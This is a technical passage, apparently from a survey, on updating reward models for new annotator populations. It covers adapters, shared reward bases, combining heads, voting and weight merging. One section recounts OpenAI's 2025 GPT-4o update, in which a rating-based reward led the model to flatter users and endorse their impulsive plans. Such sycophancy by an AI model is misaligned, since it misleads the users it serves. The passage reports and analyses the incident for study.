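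The drawback is that a frozen backbone supplies only the features it learned in earlier training. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by simulating users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. They trained one reward model on all the raters' comparisons without distinguishing between raters. They then refitted its last layer separately for each of 500 new users, using ten comparisons per user, but on average this did not improve its predictions of their preferences. A model that had distinguished between raters while learning its features reached about 70% accuracy with the same ten comparisons per user.

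Most existing reward models are of the first kind, so this result is discouraging for anyone who plans to add a head to one. It is likely because opposite tastes cancel, as they do for bluntness in a 50:50 pool, so training does little to make the model represent the disputed feature. But ten comparisons are also very few for refitting a whole layer, and a new population would normally supply thousands.

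Training the backbone along with the new head removes this limit but reintroduces forgetting. The existing populations' head would keep its weights but receive different features, so its scores would drift. To prevent this, the developer would need to use replay or a penalty when training the backbone, or store the old backbone as a second complete model.

### Low-rank adapters

An adapter changes the backbone while keeping the original weights intact. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the developer freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows:

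$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

With $d = k = 4096$ and a rank $r$ of 16, the adapter has 131,072 weights, while the original matrix has 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from the old model. Each group can have its own adapter, and switching off the new group's adapter restores the old scores exactly.

With the adapter on, the model can still forget what it learned before. That would hurt the new population too, since they also want, for example, a recipe to give the right oven temperature. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of forgetting in robotics. It started from reward models for tasks such as closing a drawer and used between 20 and 400 synthetic comparisons to add a style preference, such as closing the drawer from the right. It compared adding an adapter with retraining the full reward model on six simulated tasks, each with two amounts of data. Robots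 trained on the adapted model did better at the original task in all 12 cases and followed the new style better in eight. In a test with a real four-legged robot, the robot followed a person successfully in 65% of 20 trials with the adapted model and in 10% with the fully retrained one.

The results vary a lot between runs, and the reward model had only three layers of 256 units. The new preferences were also compatible with the old task, since a robot that closes a drawer from the right still closes it. The experiments show that adapters reduce forgetting when data are scarce, but they don't show what happens when new judges want the opposite of what the old ones wanted.

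### A shared basis of reward functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, share everything except a handful of weights per person. Their model computes $K$ scores for each response, called basis rewards, and person $u$ combines them with a personal weight vector $w_u$:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot R(x,y), \qquad R(x,y) = A\,e(x,y).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the list of features from a frozen backbone and $A$ is a matrix with $K$ rows. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss to fit $A$ and the existing annotators' weight vectors jointly. It averages the loss over each person's pairs before combining people, so someone who labels 1,000 pairs counts no more than someone who labels ten. When a new annotator arrives, the developer freezes $A$ and fits only that person's weight vector $w_u$, which might contain eight numbers. Barreto and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same design, except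 that they also train the backbone before freezing it.

In LoRe, Bose and colleagues require the personal weights to be non-negative and add up to one, which makes opposed preferences awkward to represent. With only one basis reward, everyone must rank responses in the same order. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights instead. On simulated people with opposed tastes, LoRe scored 51% with one basis reward, while the version with negative weights scored 89%. LoRe needed a second basis reward, opposed to the first, to catch up.

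Even with negative weights, a frozen basis can express only the differences that the incumbents' data contained. In the two-group example, the incumbents' pairs varied only in bluntness, so a basis learned from them has one useful direction, (1, 0). A personal weight of −1 gives the newcomers (−1, 0) and lowers their loss from 2.5 to 0.5. The remaining 0.5 comes from local examples, which no multiple of (1, 0) can represent. If two replies are equally blunt and only one names the local regulator, the model scores them as a tie, however many comparisons the newcomers supply. LoRe's constraint would keep the newcomers at (1, 0), with the full loss of 2.5.

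Barreto and colleagues' theory shows how the variety of raters limits what a model can learn about other people. Suppose $m$ raters each judge $n$ pairs. For a given model and large $m$, the gap between its average loss on their data and its average loss on the whole population is, with high probability, at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

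where $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, $V_{\text{between}}$ how much the average loss varies between people, and $g$ grows with the certainty required. More comparisons per person shrink only the first term. With a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person.

The bound also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve, and a new population violates that assumption. So even with 10,000 existing raters, the bound doesn't guarantee that the learned basis will fit newcomers who care about something those raters never judged.

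| Design | What the newcomers add | Can the incumbents' scores change? | Limit on what the newcomers can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head, frozen backbone | One head, about 4,096 weights | No | The existing features |
| New head, trainable backbone | One head and a changed backbone | Yes | Mainly the amount of data |
| Adapter per group | Often about 1% of the weights | Only with the adapter on | The adapter's rank |
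| Frozen basis | A few weights per person | No | The span of the basis |

### Does fitting new people improve predictions?

Bose and colleagues reported large gains from personal weights on PRISM, a data set with judgments from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They learned the basis from 643 people and tested it on 643 others, with about four training comparisons for each new person. Accuracy on the new people's judgments was 71.0%, compared with 61.0% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

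Later checks did not reproduce that advantage. In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues reported a formatting error in the released code. The code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from the punctuation. In their rerun, fixing the error lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model they had started from. Their correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the error also affected the published figures.

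*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also reran LoRe with a different backbone. For new people in PRISM, LoRe scored 59.7% and the ordinary model 60.2%. LoRe was ahead by 0.6 to 2 points on summaries of Reddit posts and behind by about 2 points on simulated users.

Eldagla and colleagues then tested directly whether personal weights help. They split each person's weights into a population average $\bar w$ and a personal deviation $\delta_u$, so that

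$$r_u(x,y) = R(x,y)\cdot(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

The basis and the population average were fitted on 140 people from Community Alignment and then frozen, and only a deviation $\delta_u$ was learned for each of 60 other people. Setting $\delta_u$ to zero gives everyone the population average, which makes it easy to see what the deviation contributes.

| Comparisons per new person | Original reward model | Population average | With personal deviation |
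|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Fitting personal deviations for the new people never beat giving them the population average. The deviations didn't help the people in the training data either, even when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty on large deviations or looked only at people with more than 200 comparisons.

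A null result like this could mean the method is too weak to find personal tastes. To check, they gave two groups of users in the PRISM data opposite artificial preferences, with 15 comparisons per person. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find strong individual differences in that amount of data. It may still miss weaker differences, or ones the frozen features don't encode.

Lee and colleagues' own method offers some evidence on the other side. It represents each person with a probability distribution instead of a fixed weight vector, and during training it discounts comparisons on which that person's likely basis rewards disagree. On new people in PRISM it reached 61.6%, 1.4 points above the ordinary model. But they didn't compare it with the same model using average weights for everyone, so the gain may come from the shared part. In Eldagla and colleagues' test, the shared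 part accounted for the whole gain over the original reward model.

These results don't show that a new population needs no weights of its own. The 60 new people came from the same pool as the other 140, and the test used only English comparisons, which probably removed much of the variation between countries. In a more relevant test from the same study, Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people from Community Alignment into two random halves. The average direction fitted on one half predicted the other half's judgments almost as well as that half's own direction (67.0% against 67.2%). The average direction fitted on PRISM scored only 59.8% on Community Alignment, compared with 70.5% for Community Alignment's own direction and 63.6% for the original reward model.

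Giving each data set its own head helped considerably, but giving each person their own weight vector didn't. The two data sets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their people, so we can't attribute the gap to taste alone. Still, for a developer with thousands of pairs from a new group, these results favor one well-estimated head for the group over thousands of poorly estimated individual ones.

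### Routing each user to a head

Separate heads resolve the conflict completely if each user can get a different answer. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A single answer satisfies at most 51% of them, but a system that knows each user's group can satisfy everyone. With best-of-N selection, the developer only has to rank the candidates with the head for the user's group. Reinforcement learning is harder, because the developer needs a separate language model for each group or one that adjusts its answers to the group.

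Routing requires knowing which group a user belongs to, but some users are anonymous and others belong to several groups. Demographic categories may also be a poor substitute for a person's own judgments. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, looked for links between six characteristics of PRISM's participants and how they used a rating scale. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. This finding is about how people use the scale, not which responses they prefer, but it is a reason not to assume that people in one category judge alike.

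Some outputs have many readers, such as a summary at the top of a shared document or a statement on behalf of a committee. The developer can't choose a head based on one reader's population and has to combine the heads.

### Adding the heads' scores

The obvious way to combine heads is a weighted sum. With weight $w$ on the incumbents' head and $1-w$ on the newcomers', the two-group example gives

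$$w\,(1, 0) + (1-w)\,(-1, 1) = (2w-1,\; 1-w).$$

| Weight on incumbents | Combined weights | Incumbents' loss | Newcomers' loss | Blunt reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.02 | 2.03 | 67% |
| 75% | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.125 | 1.41 | 56% |
| 50% | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.625 | 38% |

The weight on bluntness is the same as under pooling with the same shares. The weight on local examples is below the 1 that pooling gives, because the sum treats the 0 in the incumbents' head as indifference. At 90%, the result is the same as with a plain penalty of strength 9.

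The blunt, generic reply to the question about the phone bill scores higher overall until the newcomers' weight reaches one third. The threshold is below one half because the newcomers' head favors the gentle, local reply by 2 points, while the incumbents' head favors the blunt one by only 1. In a weighted sum, a group's influence depends on the size of its score margins as well as its official weight.

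### The scale problem

What sets the size of a margin is how uniformly a group's members agree. If a share $p$ of a group prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the scores differ by

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A group that agrees 90% of the time yields a margin of 2.20, and one that agrees 60% of the time yields 0.41. If the two groups favor opposite responses and the developer weights their heads equally, the combined score favors the response preferred by the more uniform group. The other group's head would need more than five times as much weight as the first to produce a tie.

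With two groups of equal size, the more uniform group's choice would also win a head count, by 130 people to 70 if each group has 100 members. With more groups, the sum and the head count can disagree. Suppose one group of 100 people prefers response A by 90 to 10, and five other groups of 100 each prefer B by 60 to 40. B has 310 supporters and A has 290, so a majority of people and five of the six groups prefer B. But the sum picks A, because the five groups' margins add up to 2.03, less than the first group's 2.20.

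A wide margin may mean that a group's members share a firm view, or that they followed strict labeling instructions while the other group's annotators were careless or received hard pairs. If a group's members agree perfectly, the ideal margin is infinite, so the actual margin depends on when training stops and how strongly it penalizes large weights. None of these causes is a good reason to give a group more say.

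One response is to calibrate the scores. Raj's method fits a straight line for each rater $j$ that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j\, r(x,y) + \beta_j.$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ measures how widely a person spreads their ratings, and the offset $\beta_j$ measures how generous they are. A line fitted to few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each estimate towards the population average, and pulls harder the less data there is. For 1,394 people in PRISM, the typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points with one shared line to 23.3 with individual lines. Predictions improved for 71.9% of people and got worse for 28.1%. Raj warns that people with few ratings may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups, and recommends checking the effect on minority raters. Newly added annotators will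 often have few ratings too.

Calibration corrects for differences in how people use the scale, but it doesn't represent disagreement. A line with a positive slope keeps every response in the same order, so the model ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly before and after calibration. A developer could fit such lines to separate heads and add the results, but a group that uses the whole scale from 0 to 100 would then outweigh one that stays between 40 and 60. Dividing each head's scores by their typical spread avoids this, but it gives a group that hardly cares as much influence as one that cares a great deal. The lines' offsets don't affect how the summed scores rank responses, but they matter if the developer compares the groups' score levels, as some worst-group objectives do.

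### An added reward at OpenAI

OpenAI described a practical failure of combined rewards in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). On April 25, 2025, the company released a GPT-4o update that led the model to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

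If each reward signal is treated as a separate head, the ChatGPT users who clicked the rating buttons were the new population. Suppose the main reward model scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the rating-based reward scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. The sum then favors the flattering answer by half a point, even though the main reward model has forgotten nothing. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or spread of its reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure came from differences in scale. Trials with a small share of users had looked favorable before the release, but they gave little reassurance because they also relied on whether users liked the answers.

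### Letting the heads vote

Voting avoids the scale problem by ignoring how far apart the scores are. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a voting system that first learns a basis of reward functions and, for each annotator, a set of weights that combines them into a personal reward model. When someone asks a question, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To add newcomers, the developer fits their weights over the frozen basis and adds their reward models to the jury pool. Multiplying a juror's weights by any positive number leaves its ranking unchanged, so nobody gains influence from having larger scores.

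Freedman tried this with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The basis was six moral concerns, including care, authority and purity, and she set by hand how much weight each century's population tended to give each one. Rankings from the fitted jurors matched the true ones on 86% to 91% of pairs. She then drew 200 juries of 30 for each of three questions. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases. The choice of rule mattered more for mixed juries, which had ten jurors from each century. The percentages below are the share of juries that chose the most frequent winner.

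| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Answer 6 (55%) | Answer 6 (67%) | Answer 8 (66%) | Answer 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | Answer 4 (47%) | Answer 4 (41%) | Answer 6 (70%) | Answer 6 (80%) |
| Witchcraft | Answer 3 (63%) | Answer 3 (88%) | Answer 3 (93%) | Answer 3 (81%) |

Plurality counts only first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots on to their next choice. On gender equality and marriage, both rules picked the answer that the 16th-century juries preferred. Borda and Copeland, which use the whole ranking, picked the 20th-century juries' answer. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors ranked the answers very similarly, with an average correlation above 0.7, while the 20th-century jurors hardly agreed (below 0.1). Voting on rankings removes the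 advantage of large scores, but a rule based on first choices can still favor the more uniform group, because its first choices are split among fewer answers.

Freedman nonetheless prefers instant runoff, because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change its result, as it can under the Borda count.

The simulation can't show how well a frozen basis represents new concerns, because its annotators and its basis came from the same six concerns. Real juries may also be less varied than simulated ones. Freedman co-authored the November test in which personal weights did not improve on the population average. If that result holds more generally, 30 jurors fitted on real people's data would mostly vote the same way, and the voting rule would hardly matter.

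Giving each population its own head makes the votes more reliable. But if two heads vote between two answers, with weights set by group size, the larger group wins every disagreement, even if it is only slightly larger and the smaller group feels much more strongly. A weighted sum of the heads' scores at least lets the smaller group prevail when the gap between its scores for the two answers is much wider than the larger group's.

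Freedman also suggests retiring jurors after a fixed number of rounds, so that the jury keeps up with changes in society and avoids value lock-in. If the population's values move by at most $\delta$ per round and jurors serve for $\omega$ rounds, the average lag is at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$, or $2\delta$ for five rounds. A shorter term reduces the lag but leaves fewer jurors to represent the population. Retired jurors lose their influence even though the developer still has their weights and could reproduce their judgments exactly.

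## What happens to disagreement when separate reward models are merged?

Separate heads keep each group's judgments intact, but the developer has to store them all and combine them, or choose between them, for every answer. Merging produces one ordinary reward model instead. The developer trains one model on the incumbents' pairs and another on the newcomers', then combines the two sets of weights by arithmetic, with no further training. The simplest rule is a weighted average,

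$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{inc}} + \mu\,\theta_{\text{new}},$$

where the mixing coefficient $\mu$ is the newcomers' share. The main practical attraction is that this requires none of the old pairs. A developer who has only the incumbents' finished model can still merge it, and two organizations can merge their models without showing each other any data.

### When averaging works

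A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good models can produce a useless one. Two networks trained from different random starts may store the same feature in different places, and averaging then mixes unrelated weights. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which accuracy collapsed for this reason. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually have weights close enough for averaging to work.

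The condition they have to meet is *linear mode connectivity*. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, state it for reward models. For every $\mu$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{Acc}(\theta_{\text{merged}}) \ge (1-\mu)\,\text{Acc}(\theta_{\text{inc}}) + \mu\,\text{Acc}(\theta_{\text{new}}).$$

They confirmed the condition for models trained on the same labels, where it is useful because merging two models with 76% accuracy gives a model with at least 76%. It guarantees much less when the groups disagree. Suppose that, on the newcomers' pairs where the incumbents would choose the opposite response, the newcomers' model orders 90% correctly and the incumbents' model 10%. An equal merge then needs only 50% accuracy on those pairs to meet the condition, which is no better than chance. Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026), in *Self-Soupervision*, note that researchers know of only a few cases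 in which the condition holds. Their list includes models fine-tuned with different rewards, but not models trained on groups of people who contradict each other.

### What an equal merge gives away

In the two-group example, averaging the two heads' weights is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of their scores. An equal merge gives weights of (0, 0.5), while equal pooling gives (0, 1), which is better for the newcomers and no worse for the incumbents. Merging therefore halves the weight on local examples, even though neither group opposed it. This merge easily satisfies the connectivity condition, so a merge can meet that condition and still be inefficient.

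Averaging can dilute the incumbents' uncontested judgments in the same way. Suppose the old model learned a weight of 1 on correct arithmetic from the incumbents' pairs, while the newcomers' model was trained from the original language model on pairs that never tested arithmetic. The newcomers' model has a weight of 0 on correct arithmetic, so the average is 0.5. This is forgetting, even though nobody trained the old model on anything new. In this example, the developer can avoid it by starting the newcomers' training from the old reward model, so that both models have a weight of 1. An equal merge then undoes half of every change from training on the newcomers' pairs, whether accidental damage, an uncontested improvement or a reversal of the incumbents' preferences.

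*Fisher merging* corrects the inefficiency by weighting each entry by its importance to each model:

$$\theta_k = \frac{F_{\text{inc},k}\,\theta_{\text{inc},k} + F_{\text{new},k}\,\theta_{\text{new},k}}{F_{\text{inc},k} + F_{\text{new},k}}.$$

The importances $F$, which elastic weight consolidation also uses, are (1, 0) for the incumbents and (1, 1) for the newcomers, so the merge gives (0, 1), the same result as equal pooling. But computing the incumbents' importances requires their old data, so merging loses some of its practical appeal.

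### Task arithmetic and sign election

Other rules work with *task vectors*, the changes that training made to a shared base model. For group $g$, the task vector is $\tau_g = \theta_g - \theta_{\text{base}}$, and task arithmetic adds a multiple of their sum to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_g \tau_g.$$

With two groups and $\lambda = \tfrac12$, this is the equal average. With $\lambda = 1$ and a base at (0, 0), it gives (0, 1), which is as good as pooling. However, setting $\lambda = 1$ also doubles every change that both groups made, so if both had learned a weight of 1 on arithmetic, the merged model would have a weight of 2. No single value suits the whole model, because a feature that only one group taught needs $\lambda = 1$ and a feature that both taught needs $\lambda = \tfrac12$.

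TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) handles both kinds of feature. It first resets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, keeping perhaps the largest 20%. For each weight $k$ it then adds up the remaining changes $\hat\tau_{g,k}$ and takes the sign of the total, $s_k = \text{sgn}\big(\sum_g \hat\tau_{g,k}\big)$. Finally, it averages only the changes that have this sign:

$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{g \in A_k} \hat\tau_{g,k}, \qquad A_k = \{g : \text{sgn}(\hat\tau_{g,k}) = s_k\}.$$

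The arithmetic weight is 1 because both groups moved it there. The weight on local examples is also 1, because the rule ignores the incumbents' zero. On bluntness, the changes of +1 and −1 cancel, so the formula chooses neither sign, but any difference in size would decide it. If the newcomers' training ends at −1.1 instead of −1, the rule keeps their change and discards the incumbents'.

| Merge from a base at (0, 0) | Weights $(t_1, t_2)$ | Incumbents' loss | Newcomers' loss | Blunt reply preferred |
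|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.625 | 38% |
| Fisher merging | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Task arithmetic, $\lambda = 1$ | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| TIES, newcomers moved to −1.1 | (−1.1, 1) | 2.205 | 0.005 | 11% |
| TIES, incumbents moved to 1.1 | (1.1, 1) | 0.005 | 2.205 | 52% |

The distance a model moves depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and how uniformly the annotators agree, so merging has its own version of the scale problem that affects separate heads. The number of people in each group has no direct effect, but the number of models does. A developer who trained two models on the incumbents' data and merged both with the newcomers' model would double the incumbents' vote on every sign.

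The result also depends on the choice of base. If the developer uses the old reward model as the base, the incumbents' task vector is zero, so the newcomers' task vector determines every sign and the merged model ends at (−1, 1).

*SimMerge* (2026) gives a similar rule for two models. Its mixing coefficient applies only where the two entries have the same sign. Where the signs conflict, the rule keeps the larger entry in full and discards the other. A developer who set the coefficient to give the newcomers 10% might therefore believe that the incumbents were protected, although the coefficient has no effect on the conflicting weights.

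Yadav and colleagues treat opposite signs as interference between tasks. That is reasonable when one model learned to summarize and the other to classify, since how one task is done doesn't matter to the other. When the models learned from people who disagree, the conflicting signs may encode those people's judgments. One group's outright win in the table depends on bluntness having its own weight. In a real network, the preference is spread over millions of weights, each group's sign would prevail in some of them, and it is hard to predict how the merged model would score a blunt reply.

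Merging also scored well below joint training in their experiments, which used tasks with correct answers. The figures are average accuracies, and any merging settings were tuned on a validation set.

| | Language model (T5-large) | Image model (ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| One model trained on all the tasks | 88.1% | 88.9% |
| Equal average | 59.6% | 65.8% |
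| Fisher merging | 64.6% | 68.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 73.3% | 70.1% |
| TIES | 76.9% | 73.6% |

The gap is probably smaller for today's reward models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight models with between 1 and 64 billion weights each. Merging worked better with larger models and with models that had already learned to follow instructions. At the largest sizes, the choice of merging method made little difference. On tasks that none of the models had trained on, merges of eight large models often did better than joint training. A larger network has room for more tasks, but a single score still can't satisfy two groups who want opposite things.

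### Reward models that researchers have merged

The first reward models combined in this way all learned from the same preferences. For *WARM* (weight averaged reward models), Ramé and colleagues trained up to ten models on comparisons of summaries labeled by a larger language model, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and similar settings between runs. Averaging two reward models raised accuracy by less than a point on 92,000 comparisons of summaries from other language models. The effect on reinforcement learning was much larger. A language model trained against the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model, as judged by the same kind of AI labeler that had produced the training labels.

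They also swapped 25% of the training labels. The averaged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than an ensemble, which runs both models and averages their scores. It also did better on new summaries. They explain this with a simplified network that has a layer that detects features and a head that weighs them. If each run learns a feature with probability $p$, an ensemble of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$. Averaging the weights shrinks both the detector and the head, so the feature's weight is proportional to $p^2$. Features that few runs learn therefore get almost no weight, and these tend to be the ones a model uses to memorize errors.

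Averaging the networks suppresses rare features, which helps when the runs differ only by chance. When the runs differ by population, those rare features include preferences that only one group holds. If one of five groups values local examples, averaging the scores would keep a fifth of that feature's weight, while averaging the networks would keep a twenty-fifth. The dilution would be milder if pretraining had already taught all five networks to detect local examples, because only the heads would then differ. Averaging the networks is still a risky way to add a minority population, because it suppresses the minority's preferences in the same way as mislabeled pairs.

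*DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a domain to a reward model without adding annotators. It averages the backbone of a reward model trained on general preferences with that of a language model trained on mathematics, giving the language model a weight of 35%, and keeps the reward model's head. Accuracy on the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 68.2% to 85.2%, while accuracy on its difficult chat questions fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. The method needs no preference pairs from mathematicians, which saves the expense of collecting them but also means that no new person's judgment enters the model. The backbone gains mathematical knowledge, but the head trained on the original annotators' preferences still scores the answers.

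In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to images by merging a text reward model with a model that can process images. On a test of image-related answers, the text reward model alone ordered 38.9% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Simple averaging reached 51.0%, and task arithmetic combined with DARE, which deletes random entries of the task vectors and scales up the rest, reached 59.7%. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) merged successive versions of one language model during preference training. The only disagreement in their experiments came from labels flipped at random.

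No published study seems to have merged reward models from populations that disagree and then measured each population's accuracy. Ramé and colleagues suggested combining models from "different (clusters of) labelers" but did not try it. The closest experiment is probably a baseline in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), in which each client trains a copy of a language model on its own comparisons and a server averages the copies. The paper reports win rates for the merged model as a whole, so readers can't tell which clients were worse off after the merge.

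Federated training of this kind normally repeats the cycle many times, which gradually removes the average's inefficiency in the two-group example. After the first merge at (0, 0.5), the incumbents' copy trains to (1, 0.5) and the newcomers' to (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 0.75), the next is (0, 0.875), and the sequence approaches the pooled result of (0, 1). The incumbents' pairs can stay private throughout, but training still requires them, so a developer who has lost them can't use this method.

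### The benchmark as a hidden judge

Developers sometimes use a standard mixing coefficient, but more often they try several and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. On the ViT-B/32 image model, tuning the coefficient raised task arithmetic's score from 60.4% with the recommended default to 70.1%. Lin and colleagues set DogeRM's coefficient with a small set of examples from the target domain and recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. Li and colleagues tuned theirs on 400 examples, found that the best settings varied by benchmark, and concluded that the validation set needs careful curation. When the models represent different people, the validation set also determines how much each group counts, as it does when a developer tunes the strength of a penalty.

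Suppose the developer in the two-group example picks $\mu$ to minimize the average loss on a validation set in which a share $s$ of the pairs comes from newcomers. Along the line between the two models, the incumbents' loss is $2\mu^2$ and the newcomers' is $2.5(1-\mu)^2$. Weighting these by $1-s$ and $s$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu = \frac{5s}{4+s}.$$

| Newcomers' share of validation pairs | Newcomers' share of the merge | Weights $(t_1, t_2)$ | Incumbents' loss | Newcomers' loss |
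|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | (1, 0) | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 12% | (0.76, 0.12) | 0.03 | 1.93 |
| 25% | 29% | (0.41, 0.29) | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 56% | (−0.11, 0.56) | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 100% | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

The formula doesn't include the number of training pairs. If all 400 validation pairs come from incumbents, the best coefficient is 0 and the developer discards the newcomers' model, even if newcomers labeled 100,000 pairs to train it. If the developer uses a public benchmark instead, the coefficient depends on the preferences of the benchmark's annotators, who may come from neither group. If those annotators prefer blunt answers, the merged model will score blunt answers higher, but the developer will see only that the benchmark score went up.

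Fu and Xue automate the choice of merging weights by learning them from preference pairs. Without an added term that favors even weights, nearly all the weight tended to go to a single version of the model. If each version represented a different annotator group, the same tendency could remove a group from the merge.

Equal weights need no validation set, but each group's influence then depends on how people were divided into models. For example, splitting the newcomers by country into two models raises their share of an equal merge from a half to two thirds. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that methods with a separate model for each group rely on the groups being stable and coherent, that narrow groups may have too little data, and that broad ones can hide differences among their members.

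### Leaving the coefficient open

A developer might prefer not to fix the coefficient during training if it amounts to a decision about whose judgment counts. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object that fixing trade-offs in advance shifts responsibility to engineers and makes the result less transparent. They train one language model per reward, starting from the same network, and choose the mixture afterwards. With two rewards, varying the coefficient produces a range of models from two training runs. The usual alternative, training on a weighted sum of the rewards, takes a separate run for every trade-off.

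On two summarization tasks, the range was about as good as the one from those separate runs, slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts. For quadratic rewards, Rame and colleagues also prove a result, but it only limits how far a mixture can fall short of the best possible model. In the two-group example, averaging would give exactly the pooled minimum if both groups' losses were equally curved in every direction. It falls short along local examples because the incumbents' loss is flat in that direction.

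In one of their tests, the specialists did conflict. They trained models to locate small, medium or large objects in pictures, and training on small objects reduced accuracy on large ones. An equal average of the specialists performed about as well as the model they had all started from, because the opposing changes had largely cancelled, as they do for bluntness.

To cover a range of trade-offs by plain averaging, the developer has to keep every specialist's full weights. Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, reduce the storage to one merged model and a small adjustable part:

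$$\theta(\gamma) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_g \lambda_g \tau_g + \sum_g \gamma_g M_g.$$

The shares $\gamma_g$ add up to 1 and set how much each specialist should count. The matrices $M_g$ have low rank, like the adapters in the previous section, and a single optimization fits them for many randomly drawn values of $\gamma$. In an image model, they increased the number of weights by about 0.5%. For a reward model, a developer could publish the whole range of models and let each user, or an elected body, choose $\gamma$.

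The method would do less here than its name implies, because the version that needs no data defines its objectives as distances from the specialists' weights. In the two-group example, if the specialists are the ends of the range, the result is again the straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 1). Except at the newcomers' end, every point on that line is worse for the newcomers, and no better for the incumbents, than a model with the same weight on bluntness and full weight on local examples.

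A second version uses unlabeled examples to train the merged model to make confident predictions on each specialist's task. Confidence is a sensible stand-in for accuracy in image classification, but training for it could backfire with preferences. A reward model that compromises between groups that disagree about bluntness predicts something close to a tie, and the objective would push it to strongly favor one response. Without labels, the training has no information about which response either group prefers.

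## Which of the newcomers' judgments reach the training set?

Every update method covered so far starts from a finished set of the newcomers' preference pairs. By then the developer has chosen which responses the newcomers could compare, and has often discarded labels that looked wrong or given some less weight. These steps can settle a disagreement between the groups before training begins. If the developer in the two-group example drops every label in which a newcomer chose the gentler of two replies, no replay share, penalty or mixing coefficient can recover the newcomers' view on bluntness.

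### Labels that the old model rejects

For the image reward model *HPSv3++*, annotators produced about 145,000 preference pairs for how well images followed the prompt and 164,000 for appearance. The developers then checked each pair with the old HPSv3 and with Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that reads images. They discarded a pair if both models preferred the image the annotator had rejected. They also removed duplicates and pairs with garbled prompts. About 95,000 and 117,000 pairs remained, and the paper doesn't say how many of the roughly 97,000 removed pairs were dropped for each reason.

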